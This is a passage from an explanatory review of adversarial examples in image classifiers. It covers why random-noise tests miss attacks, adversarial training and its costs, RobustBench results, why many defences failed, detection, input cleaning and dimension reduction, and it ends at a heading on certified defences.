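One example is already enough for high accuracy, so the extra data are needed only for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the gap between the number of examples needed for accuracy and for robustness widens with dimension. If the noise grows as fast as it can while one example is still enough for accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the number of input dimensions. It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs, because their classes don't resemble two round clouds and nobody knows how many pictures would be enough for robustness.

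The other possible obstacle is computation. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find it, but no efficient algorithm of a very broad type can find it. Learning a non-robust classifier for the same task remains easy. The task is artificial, and nothing shows that recognising photographs is similar. But it proves that training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists and data is plentiful, a possibility that the measurements of concentration leave open.

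### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations cover different parts of the problem. Linearity describes how small changes add up inside a network. Faint patterns, leftover random weights and overlapping concepts could all make the same network sensitive in the directions an attacker uses. Shortages of data or computation would explain why training doesn't remove that sensitivity. The explanations conflict only when someone presents one of them as the whole cause. For example, leftover weights can't account for the relabelling experiment, and concentration can't account for the vulnerability measured on CIFAR-10.

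Dimension also means different things in these explanations. A large ambient dimension lets small changes add up to a large one, makes faint patterns worth learning and increases the amount of data needed for robustness. The explanation based on leftover weights depends on the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar gap between the huge regions a network classifies as "cat" and the variation among real cats. The argument from computation doesn't depend on geometry in the same way.

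With superposition, having fewer dimensions can make a network more vulnerable rather than less, because a layer with too few dimensions forces concepts to overlap. This qualifies the conclusion of Tyukin and colleagues that a low-dimensional feature space is one route to robustness. Fewer dimensions leave an attacker fewer directions to exploit, but this improves robustness only if the layer can still represent its concepts separately. In the experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, the most robust layer had a separate dimension for every class.

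## Why do tests with random noise miss adversarial examples?

A common way to test a classifier is to add random noise to its inputs and count the errors. High-dimensional geometry applies directly to this test because the tester chooses the distribution of the noise, whereas photographs are spread much less evenly than the points in most theorems about high dimension. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a test can miss nearly all adversarial examples. An accurate classifier can keep its answers under large random changes, yet give a different answer after a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

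### A random step rarely leads to the boundary

If an input lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, an attacker can reach the boundary by moving the input a distance ε straight towards it. In *n* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and this shortest route is typically only about 1/√*n*, so a random step has to be roughly √*n* times as long. This is about 55 times as long for an image with 3,072 pixel values and 388 times for one with 150,528. Szegedy and colleagues saw a large gap between the effects of random and chosen changes on neural networks, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) later proved the √*n* rule for linear classifiers.

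Sutton and colleagues ask how often noise succeeds if it isn't that long. If the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input, with δ at least ε, it crosses the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(*n*/2).

The part of the noise ball beyond the boundary is a cap. By Pythagoras, the rim of the cap is √(δ² − ε²) away from the boundary point nearest to the input, and the rest of the cap is closer to that point. The cap therefore fits inside half a ball of radius √(δ² − ε²), and comparing the volume of this half-ball with that of the whole noise ball gives the bound.

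With noise five times as long as the attack (δ = 5ε), the bound is 47% in three dimensions and about 3 in 10²⁸ in 3,072 dimensions. The result assumes that the boundary is flat as far as the noise reaches, but it assumes nothing about the data. It also doesn't depend much on the type of noise, because normally distributed noise and noise drawn from a cube also have almost constant length in high dimension.

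### Accuracy, vulnerability and stability in one model

Sutton and colleagues also constructed a model in which one geometrical fact makes a classifier accurate, vulnerable and stable under noise. Each of two classes lies in a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2ε apart. The classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Both classes satisfy the spread-out density condition, with a density at most *A* times uniform. Three bounds follow:

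- The classifier mislabels a random point with probability at most ½*A*(1 − ε²)^(*n*/2).
- For δ between ε and 1 + ε, the probability that no change of length δ can cause an error on a random point is at most ½*A*(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(*n*/2).
- Noise from a ball of radius δ > ε leads to an error on a random point with probability at most *A*(1 − ε²/(1 + δ)²)^(*n*/2).

With *n* = 3,072, *A* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the balls overlap heavily, but the classifier mislabels at most one point in ten million. An attacker who can make changes of length 0.2 can cause an error on all but one in ten million points, while random noise of the same size causes an error at most about twice in 100,000 tries. A random point in a 3,072-dimensional ball typically lies only 0.018 from any given flat cut through the centre, so nearly every point is on the correct side of the decision boundary and about 0.1 from it. An attacker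 can move a point that far straight towards the boundary, but random noise rarely does.

The same attack also works on many inputs. If a change pushes one point more than 0.1 past the boundary, it changes the classification of another random point of the same class with probability at least 95%.

Real photographs don't fill balls in this way, so the model is an illustration rather than an explanation of any particular network. A more general version in the same paper allows any data and a boundary with bumps of limited slope, but its guarantees depend on how far the data typically lie from the boundary.

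### Experiments with trained networks

For CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate small network for each of the 45 pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They attacked each correctly classified picture by computing the gradient of the loss once and moving the picture in that direction by 256 different Euclidean distances, up to 5. The shortest distance that caused a misclassification was usually far below 5, with an average between 0.35 and 1.5 for each pair. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a picture, changes each number by 0.018, or between four and five brightness steps.

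They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each picture on which the attack had succeeded, drawn from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. A picture counted as flipped if any of them changed the answer. The researchers did the same with Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs, and tested two ready-made networks on 20,480 ImageNet photographs.

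| Test pictures | Open to attack | Flipped by noise 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The noise figures are shares of the pictures that were vulnerable to attack, and the first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes. The noise was often severe. In one case, an attack of length 1.94 made a network misclassify a picture of a cat. Noise ten times as long, at 19.4, changed some pixel values by more than the full range from black to white but fooled the network in only 83 of 2,000 tries.

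Noise was least effective on ImageNet, whose pictures have 49 times as many numbers as those in CIFAR-10. Sutton and colleagues suggest the higher dimension may be the reason. However, the ImageNet networks also had a different design and chose among 1,000 labels instead of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

### More flips than a flat boundary allows

In the experiments, noise was much less effective than an attack, as the theory predicts, but the gap was smaller than predicted. In 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack has at most a one in ten million chance of crossing a flat boundary. Even with 2,000 tries per picture, noise should therefore flip at most 0.02% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures, but it flipped 41%. The mismatch is even greater for ImageNet, where the bound for a single try is about 10⁻³²⁹, so noise should not have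 flipped any photographs.

One likely reason is that the attacks weren't the shortest possible. Sutton and colleagues searched along a single direction per picture, so the length they recorded is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. For one pair of traffic signs, noise no longer than the recorded attack flipped the classification of 1.8% of the vulnerable test pictures, which would be impossible if that attack had been the shortest.

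A modest overestimate of the distance to the boundary could explain the CIFAR-10 result. If a flat boundary is really at 60% of the recorded distance, 2,000 random perturbations, each ten times as long as the recorded distance, are more likely than not to include one that crosses it. To produce the 41% figure, the error would have to be about this large for roughly two pictures in five. It would have to be larger for the cat picture, since 83 flips in 2,000 tries would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.6 instead of 1.94. On ImageNet, the boundary would have to be at less than a tenth of the recorded distance for about 2.5% of the vulnerable photographs.

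Another possible reason is that the boundary curves around a picture, so noise can cross it in many directions. *PixelDefend* (2017) describes an extreme case, a classifier that combines an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a separate model that estimates how probable a picture is. If the estimate is too low, the classifier rejects the picture and gives it a random label. It rejects only 175 of 10,000 test pictures, but 9,874 of 10,000 with slight noise added. It would be right about 91% of the time on ordinary pictures and 11% on noisy ones. High dimension therefore protects a classifier from noise only if the boundary is also fairly flat.

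Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested how flat the boundaries of real networks are. They searched for the shortest successful attack on each picture, first in all *n* dimensions and then using only combinations of *m* randomly chosen directions. If the boundary is flat, the restricted attack should be about √(*n*/*m*) times as long. They tested four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 pictures each, and the average was within 10% of this prediction even when *m* was only 1% of *n*. The small deviations were towards longer attacks, whereas the extra flips in Sutton and colleagues' experiments would require shorter ones.

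This makes inaccurate attack lengths the more likely explanation, but not a certain one. An attacker with 1% of the directions can choose the best combination of them, which random noise can't do. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues applies only if the boundary curves no more than a sphere with a radius at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. Nobody has shown that networks' boundaries are that flat, and noise ten times as long as the attack may reach parts of the boundary that are shaped very differently from the part nearest the picture.

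Boundaries also seem to be more complicated around adversarial examples than around ordinary pictures. *Persistent Classification* (2024) reports that noisy copies of a natural image tend to keep its label, while noisy copies of an adversarial example tend to get a different label from the adversarial example. Often their most common label is a third class, which is not the original image's label either. The paper presents this as strong evidence that adversarial examples lie in narrow cones or strongly curved regions. The finding applies less directly to two-class networks, which have no third label.

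### When noise does reveal the weakness

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case where random noise easily reveals the problem. The two classes are the halves of a ball of radius 1, and the decision boundary is the flat cut between them. The classifier makes no errors, but there is no gap between the classes. In high dimension, a typical point lies only about 1/√*n* from the cut. Noise of radius δ moves it about δ/√*n* towards or away from the cut. Both distances shrink at the same rate as *n* grows, so the probability that noise changes the answer doesn't fall to zero. For large *n* it is about 15% when δ is 0.5 and 25% when δ is 1, so a handful of tries would expose the weakness.

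If the halves are moved apart so that every point is at least a fixed distance from the boundary, the probability that random noise causes an error falls exponentially with the dimension *n*. Sutton and colleagues conclude that a small margin between the data and the boundary hides the weakness. The margin improves the classifier because an attacker has to make a larger change, but it also removes the errors that would have helped a tester find the weakness.

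How often noise causes an error depends on its length relative to the distance to the boundary. Noise five or ten times as long as that distance hardly ever crosses a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, but noise 55 times as long crosses it about 16% of the time. A tester can therefore use stronger noise, count the errors and calculate how close the boundary must be. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a formula for normally distributed noise. If a linear model makes 1% errors when the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 0.1, its boundary is about 0.23 away, whatever the dimension, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5 in a picture with 3,072 numbers. The formula also predicted the distance to the nearest error well for most test points of the models in the study.

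This qualifies the claim by Sutton and colleagues that finding a vulnerable input with noise takes exponentially many tries. The claim holds if the noise is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary, but not if its length grows with √*n*. The stronger test has its own drawback. When the boundary is not very close, the noise may have to be so strong that it hides what the picture shows, and a flat boundary near the picture says little about what happens that far away. (Randomised smoothing, which uses noise to prove robustness rather than to search for errors, raises separate questions.)

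### Training with noise

If noise rarely reaches the boundary, adding it to the training pictures should do little to push the boundary away. Sutton and colleagues tried this on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added fresh noise to each picture every time the network saw it, drawing each number's noise uniformly between −*a* and *a*. The averages over the nine pairs, for test pictures without noise, were:

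| Largest noise per number (*a*) | Accuracy | Open to attack | Average length of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The strongest noise lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, left the share of vulnerable pictures unchanged and lengthened the average attack by about a tenth. Even this small gain may not be real, because a less accurate network misclassifies more of the pictures near the boundary before any attack. Those pictures are the easiest to attack, and the average leaves them out once they are misclassified. Mild noise shortened the average attack. Noise drawn from a ball instead of a cube gave similar results.

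Geometry partly explains the small gain. The strongest noise had a length of about 32, but it typically moved a picture only about 0.6 towards any particular flat boundary. The network was therefore trained on very large changes, but hardly any of the kind an attacker would choose.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger comparison, also found that resistance to noise doesn't bring resistance to attack. It compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven picture collections. Methods aimed at noise kept accuracy on ordinary pictures high and improved accuracy under noise, but at the expense of robustness to attack. Adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness, and in most cases did better than the noise-based methods even under noise, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat. The high accuracy after noise training doesn't necessarily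 conflict with the results of Sutton and colleagues, whose mildest noise lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Some researchers treat resistance to noise as a goal in itself. They measure it as probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model's answer stays correct under a random change of limited size. Zhang and colleagues consider this more relevant to many applications than the worst case, because users often need errors to be rare rather than impossible. That is reasonable for a camera with a noisy sensor, but not when someone is deliberately looking for the rare error. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose another measure of resistance to noise, which needs only a network's inputs and outputs and gives a likely upper limit on its average error under noise.

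*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that no finite number of samples can verify even probabilistic robustness, which means that the share of perturbations that cause errors is below a given limit. Testers can only state a level of confidence. For example, if 2,000 random perturbations produce no errors, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of such perturbations would cause an error, but an attacker needs only one that does.

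## Which defences against adversarial examples have held up?

Adversarial training is the only defence without a mathematical proof that has survived years of determined attack. It trains a network on pictures that an attack has altered, but it protects the network only partly. The best networks still misclassify about a quarter of small colour photographs when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of those that others examined closely gave little or no protection.

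### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) small over pictures *x* with labels *y*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within a budget ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

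E stands for the average over the data, and δ is the change to the picture. The attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the highest loss (the inner maximum), while the defender looks for weights that keep even that loss low (the outer minimum). If the defender could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any picture would have an adversarial example within the budget.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack called projected gradient descent approximates it. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss. It then moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that exceeds the budget, and repeats. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and raising it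 keeps increasing the loss, moves of 2 take it to 105, then 107, then 108, where it stays. Training usually uses ten rounds per picture.

For the outer problem, the training program computes how the loss on the altered pictures depends on the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it, as in ordinary training. It then alters the next batch of pictures to fool the updated network. Because each attack targets the current network, the network can't simply memorise one fixed set of altered pictures.

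This works only if the attack finds a loss close to the highest possible within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. For each picture, the runs ended at many different altered versions, but the final losses were almost the same. A much worse change could still exist within the budget, but gradients seldom lead to it. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They also found that robust networks have to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, because a boundary that stays a certain distance from every picture can be far more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

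"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) presented a CIFAR-10 network that classified 46% of test pictures correctly under the strongest attack the paper tried. After years of better attacks, RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, puts the network at 44.04%. Few other defences from that period have lost so little accuracy.

### The cost in computing and ordinary accuracy

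Each round of the inner attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-round attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times as much for the whole training run.

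Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by doing most of it on shrunken pictures with a one-round attack, then finishing briefly on full-size pictures with a three-round attack. In one comparison on ImageNet, halving the width and height of the pictures in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%.

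Adversarially trained networks also tend to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Papers on robustness rarely report how many more, because they don't give the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up that figure for the models on RobustBench. An exact match for the network design was available for 90 of 186 models, and the average differences for those 90 were:

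| Pictures | Budget | Exact matches | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | Maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

These averages cover both old and new models, and the newest lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking gets 93.68% of them right, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network RobustBench lists for comparison. That comparison favours the robust network, which is larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra pictures. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's records reaches 99.5%.

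Training methods can also shift the balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. A widely used variant called TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the original picture. The penalty, weighted by a number β, is for any difference between the network's answers to the original and the altered picture. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues tried several values of β on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and barely changed accuracy under attack, while raising it to 6 lowered both.

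Another defence combines a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, one such system on RobustBench, classifies 95.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 69.71% when they are attacked. A robust network of the same design as its robust component scores 93.25% and 70.69% on its own, so the combination gains about two points of ordinary accuracy and loses about one point of robustness.

### How researchers judge a defence

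Researchers have mostly settled on limiting perturbations to 8/255 in the maximum norm for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They attack every test picture within these limits and report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly.

Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, while a failed attack may have been too weak to find one. The figure can only fall as attacks improve, so researchers expect a defence to be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows exactly how the defence works.

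Adaptive attacks take skill and time, which makes results from different laboratories hard to compare. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, provides a common minimum test. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but lowers a model's score if anyone finds a stronger attack.

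AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, is fairly reliable for testing plain adversarial training but much less so for defences that add unusual parts. For adversarially trained networks with ordinary components, later attacks have usually changed AutoAttack's figure by a few hundredths of a percentage point. For Stable Neural ODE, a defence based on differential equations, AutoAttack gives an accuracy under attack of 71.28%, but adversarial examples made for a related network reduced it to 64.20%.

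### The current records

As of April 2026, the best confirmed robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack with a vision transformer, but that network was not in the ranking. For ImageNet at 4/255, the best result appears to be the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reported in 2024, 11.4 points above the previous record. They measured it themselves, using AutoAttack on 5,000 images. The ImageNet test allowed perturbations only half as large, and the network had a billion parameters, so the similar scores don't mean that ImageNet is nearly as easy to defend as CIFAR-10.

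Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose by about 22 points from 2017, the year of Mądry and colleagues' network, to October 2020, but by only 8 points from then until 2024.

Much of the improvement came from more training pictures. Two entries from 2020 use the same design and method, but the one trained with extra pictures reaches 65.87% and the one without them 57.14%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so more recent teams have used image generators to produce tens or hundreds of millions more. Wu and colleagues measured the effect directly, using a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack. A vision transformer trained only on real CIFAR-10 pictures scored 77% on unaltered pictures and 57% under attack. With nine generated pictures for every real one, it scored 94% and 74%. These results fit the argument by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness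 requires more data than ordinary accuracy. The extra pictures improved both, so the trade-off between them is not fixed.

### What more data and computing would achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures, varied the quality of the pictures, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For pictures of perfect quality it takes the form

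*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments (β here has nothing to do with TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third term, *E*, is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

According to the formula, earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters with as much computation as the previous leading network, which had 267 million, and the smaller one was about a point more robust.

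Its less encouraging long-range prediction is that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would climb slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The paper's own record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nearly nine powers of ten is very uncertain, and it assumes the same training method and a single family of network designs. The later result by Wu and colleagues still fits the pattern of slow growth, though it used a different design. Training their large transformer five times as long raised its robust accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0%.

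#### Why the ceiling may lie below 100%

Because of the predicted ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team labelled about 64% of them correctly, compared with nearly 90% for the same pictures before the attack. Assuming people would also correctly label every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

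The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. Attacks on ordinary networks usually add what looks like faint noise. A robust network relies more on shapes that people also use, so an attack has to alter those shapes. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make a horse look like something else. A robust classifier ought to change its answer in such cases, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

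Leaving out the pictures that an attack can make invalid raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. So faulty test pictures explain part of the shortfall, but people still do far better. The study was small, all three participants knew its purpose, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. The close match between the participants' 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

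### Why so many defences failed

In three large re-examinations between 2017 and 2020, researchers broke 30 of 32 published defences. The first covered ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The second, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), covered nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The third covered the other 13. The two defences that researchers did not break were both in the second re-examination, and both used adversarial training.

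All seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the data. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But if a pixel is near the edge of a rounding interval, changing it by 1 can still change its rounded value by 16. The defence blocks the usual way of finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them.

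The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients:

- It contains a step such as rounding, for which the gradient doesn't exist or is wrong.
- It makes random choices, so the gradient differs each time.
- It passes the picture through a network many times over, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Attackers have a general method against each of these. They can compute the output with the real defence and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it, average the gradient over many random choices, or reformulate the problem to avoid the long chain. They can also use attacks that need no gradient. The RobustBench entry k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output jump. It scores 18.50% under AutoAttack, and repeating Square Attack, which needs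 no gradient, was the main step in reducing this to 7.40%.

After 2018, people who proposed defences knew they had to test them adaptively, and many did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had attempted such tests. It showed that the tests were incomplete and that all thirteen defences could be circumvented. No single strategy would have defeated every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A high score on a standard suite such as AutoAttack, published the same year, is therefore limited evidence of robustness, and researchers still need to look for an attack tailored to the defence.

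RobustBench also lists four published defences from 2019 and 2020 that give almost no protection. Their robust accuracies are 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, close to the 0.0% of the undefended network. All four classify about nine in ten or more unaltered pictures correctly, so a user could not tell from everyday performance that they fail under attack.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

A model that can't classify altered pictures correctly may still be able to reject them. A detector is a classifier with one extra output, "reject". Detection looks easier than correct classification, since the detector needn't work out what the picture showed before the attack.

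*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten early detectors and found a way past every one. Some failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector was in use. The detectors relied on properties that seemed to distinguish adversarial examples from natural pictures, but these turned out to be specific to particular attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a change that fooled both it and the classifier.

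Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason for the difficulty. He proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects a picture. A detector is robust on a picture *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other picture within ε of *x*.

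The classifier takes an altered picture *z* that lies within ε/2 of the original *x* and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects *z*, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives to that picture. The search always finds one, because *x* is within ε/2 of *z* and the detector accepts *x*. The picture it finds lies within ε/2 of *z*, and so within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of *x*. Since the detector is robust up to that distance and accepted the picture, the label must be correct.

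The same idea underlies error correction, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε.

A claim of 90% robustness for a CIFAR-10 detector at 8/255 therefore implies that a classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data had about 79% robustness at 4/255. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and later tests broke many of the detectors.

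The argument's weak point is that its classifier must search every picture within ε/2 of the input, which makes it infeasible to run in thousands of dimensions. Tramèr acknowledges that an efficient robust detector could still exist if robust classification is difficult only because of computation, as in the artificial task by Bubeck and colleagues. He thinks it unlikely that computation is the only obstacle for photographs, because the evidence at the time pointed to a shortage of data, and the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. The gains since then came from more data and more computation together, so they don't settle the question. His result is best used to check whether claims about detectors are plausible.

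It does rule out one possible way around the impossibility theorems that Shafahi and colleagues had noted, which is for a classifier to answer "don't know" over most of the space. If every classifier must fail on a certain share of inputs at distance ε/2, every detector must fail on at least that share at distance ε, as long as rejecting an unaltered input counts as a failure.

The definition also favours detectors, because rejecting an altered picture never counts as an error. The PixelDefend classifier rejected nearly every picture with slight random noise. This would not count against it under the definition, even though it would make the classifier useless with a noisy camera sensor.

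### Cleaning the input

Some defences try to remove the attacker's change before the picture reaches the classifier. They use a generative model, trained on ordinary pictures, to replace the input with a similar picture that is more probable under the model. PixelDefend did this and also detected improbable pictures, but it was one of the seven defences defeated in 2018. More recent versions add random noise to the picture, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too.

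Cleaning of this kind hides gradients in two of the textbook's three ways, because it is random and runs a network many times in succession. The defence will look strong against an attack that can't follow the gradient through the whole process. Several diffusion-based defences lost much of their reported robustness once testers computed that gradient more accurately. The cleaner and the classifier together are also just another function from pictures to labels, with its own decision boundary, so cleaning helps only if that boundary lies farther from the data than the classifier's original boundary.

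Generative models have so far been more useful for producing training images. The five highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all use networks trained adversarially with generated images.

### Reducing the dimension

If high dimension makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples, as the theory in earlier sections suggests, an engineer could instead compress each picture to a few numbers before classifying it. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training pictures vary most and discards the others.

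If the engineer keeps 30 of 3,072 directions, a change in a random direction retains only about √(30/3,072), or a tenth, of its length. But an attacker can choose a change that lies entirely within those 30 directions and keeps its full length. Compression removes the weakness caused by leftover random weights, but not the weakness caused by faint patterns within the remaining directions, and it can make superposition worse. A compressed classifier still assigns a label to every full-size picture, so the theorems that cover all classifiers of such pictures also apply to it.

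Dimension reduction has done poorly as a defence in tests. Several of the ten early detectors relied on principal components, and attacks defeated all ten. *MeanSparse* (2024) applies a milder form of reduction inside a network that has already had adversarial training. It replaces any feature close to its average value with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. Under AutoAttack, this raised the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the replacement step disrupts gradients in the same way as rounding, and an attack that used a smooth approximation of the step reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. A second network scored 71.07% without the method and 72.08% with it, but the smoothed attack reduced this to 68.94%. These figures don't show that the reduction improved robustness.

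Tyukin and colleagues named concentrated data as the other route to robustness, and two of the four failed entries on RobustBench resemble it. One trains the network to confine each class to its own part of the feature space, and the other trains it to gather each class into clusters. Their robust accuracy ended at 0.28% and 0.00%. Even when the features of ordinary pictures form tight, well-separated clusters, a small change to the pixels can move a picture from one cluster to another. Concentration in feature space protects a model only if small changes to the pixels cause only small changes to the features, and these training methods did not ensure that.

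### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and reply in words, are much larger and accept any picture a user supplies. A review of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that none yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and affordable scale for such systems. It describes adversarial training as effective but hard to scale, and tied to the kind of change used in training. (Methods that come with a proof have their own limits, mainly the small distances they cover.)

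The ImageNet results by Wang and colleagues soften that judgement a little, because they show that adversarial training is possible with a billion parameters and more than a billion pictures from the web. The network was trained only against changes limited in the maximum norm, but it also beat the best comparable networks by about 14 points against changes limited in the Euclidean norm. However, both norms describe small changes to pixels, and the task was still to pick one label out of a thousand. Bartoldson and colleagues were more pessimistic. They wrote that if researchers can't defend a classifier that sorts 32-by-32 pictures into ten classes, making general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

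## What can a proof of robustness guarantee?

A certified defence comes with a proof that changing a given input by less than a stated distance, the certified radius, cannot alter the model's answer. A correct proof covers every attack within that radius, whereas measured robust accuracy can fall when someone invents a better attack. In practice the radii are small, and each proof applies to one norm, one input and one fixed model.

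### Randomised smoothing

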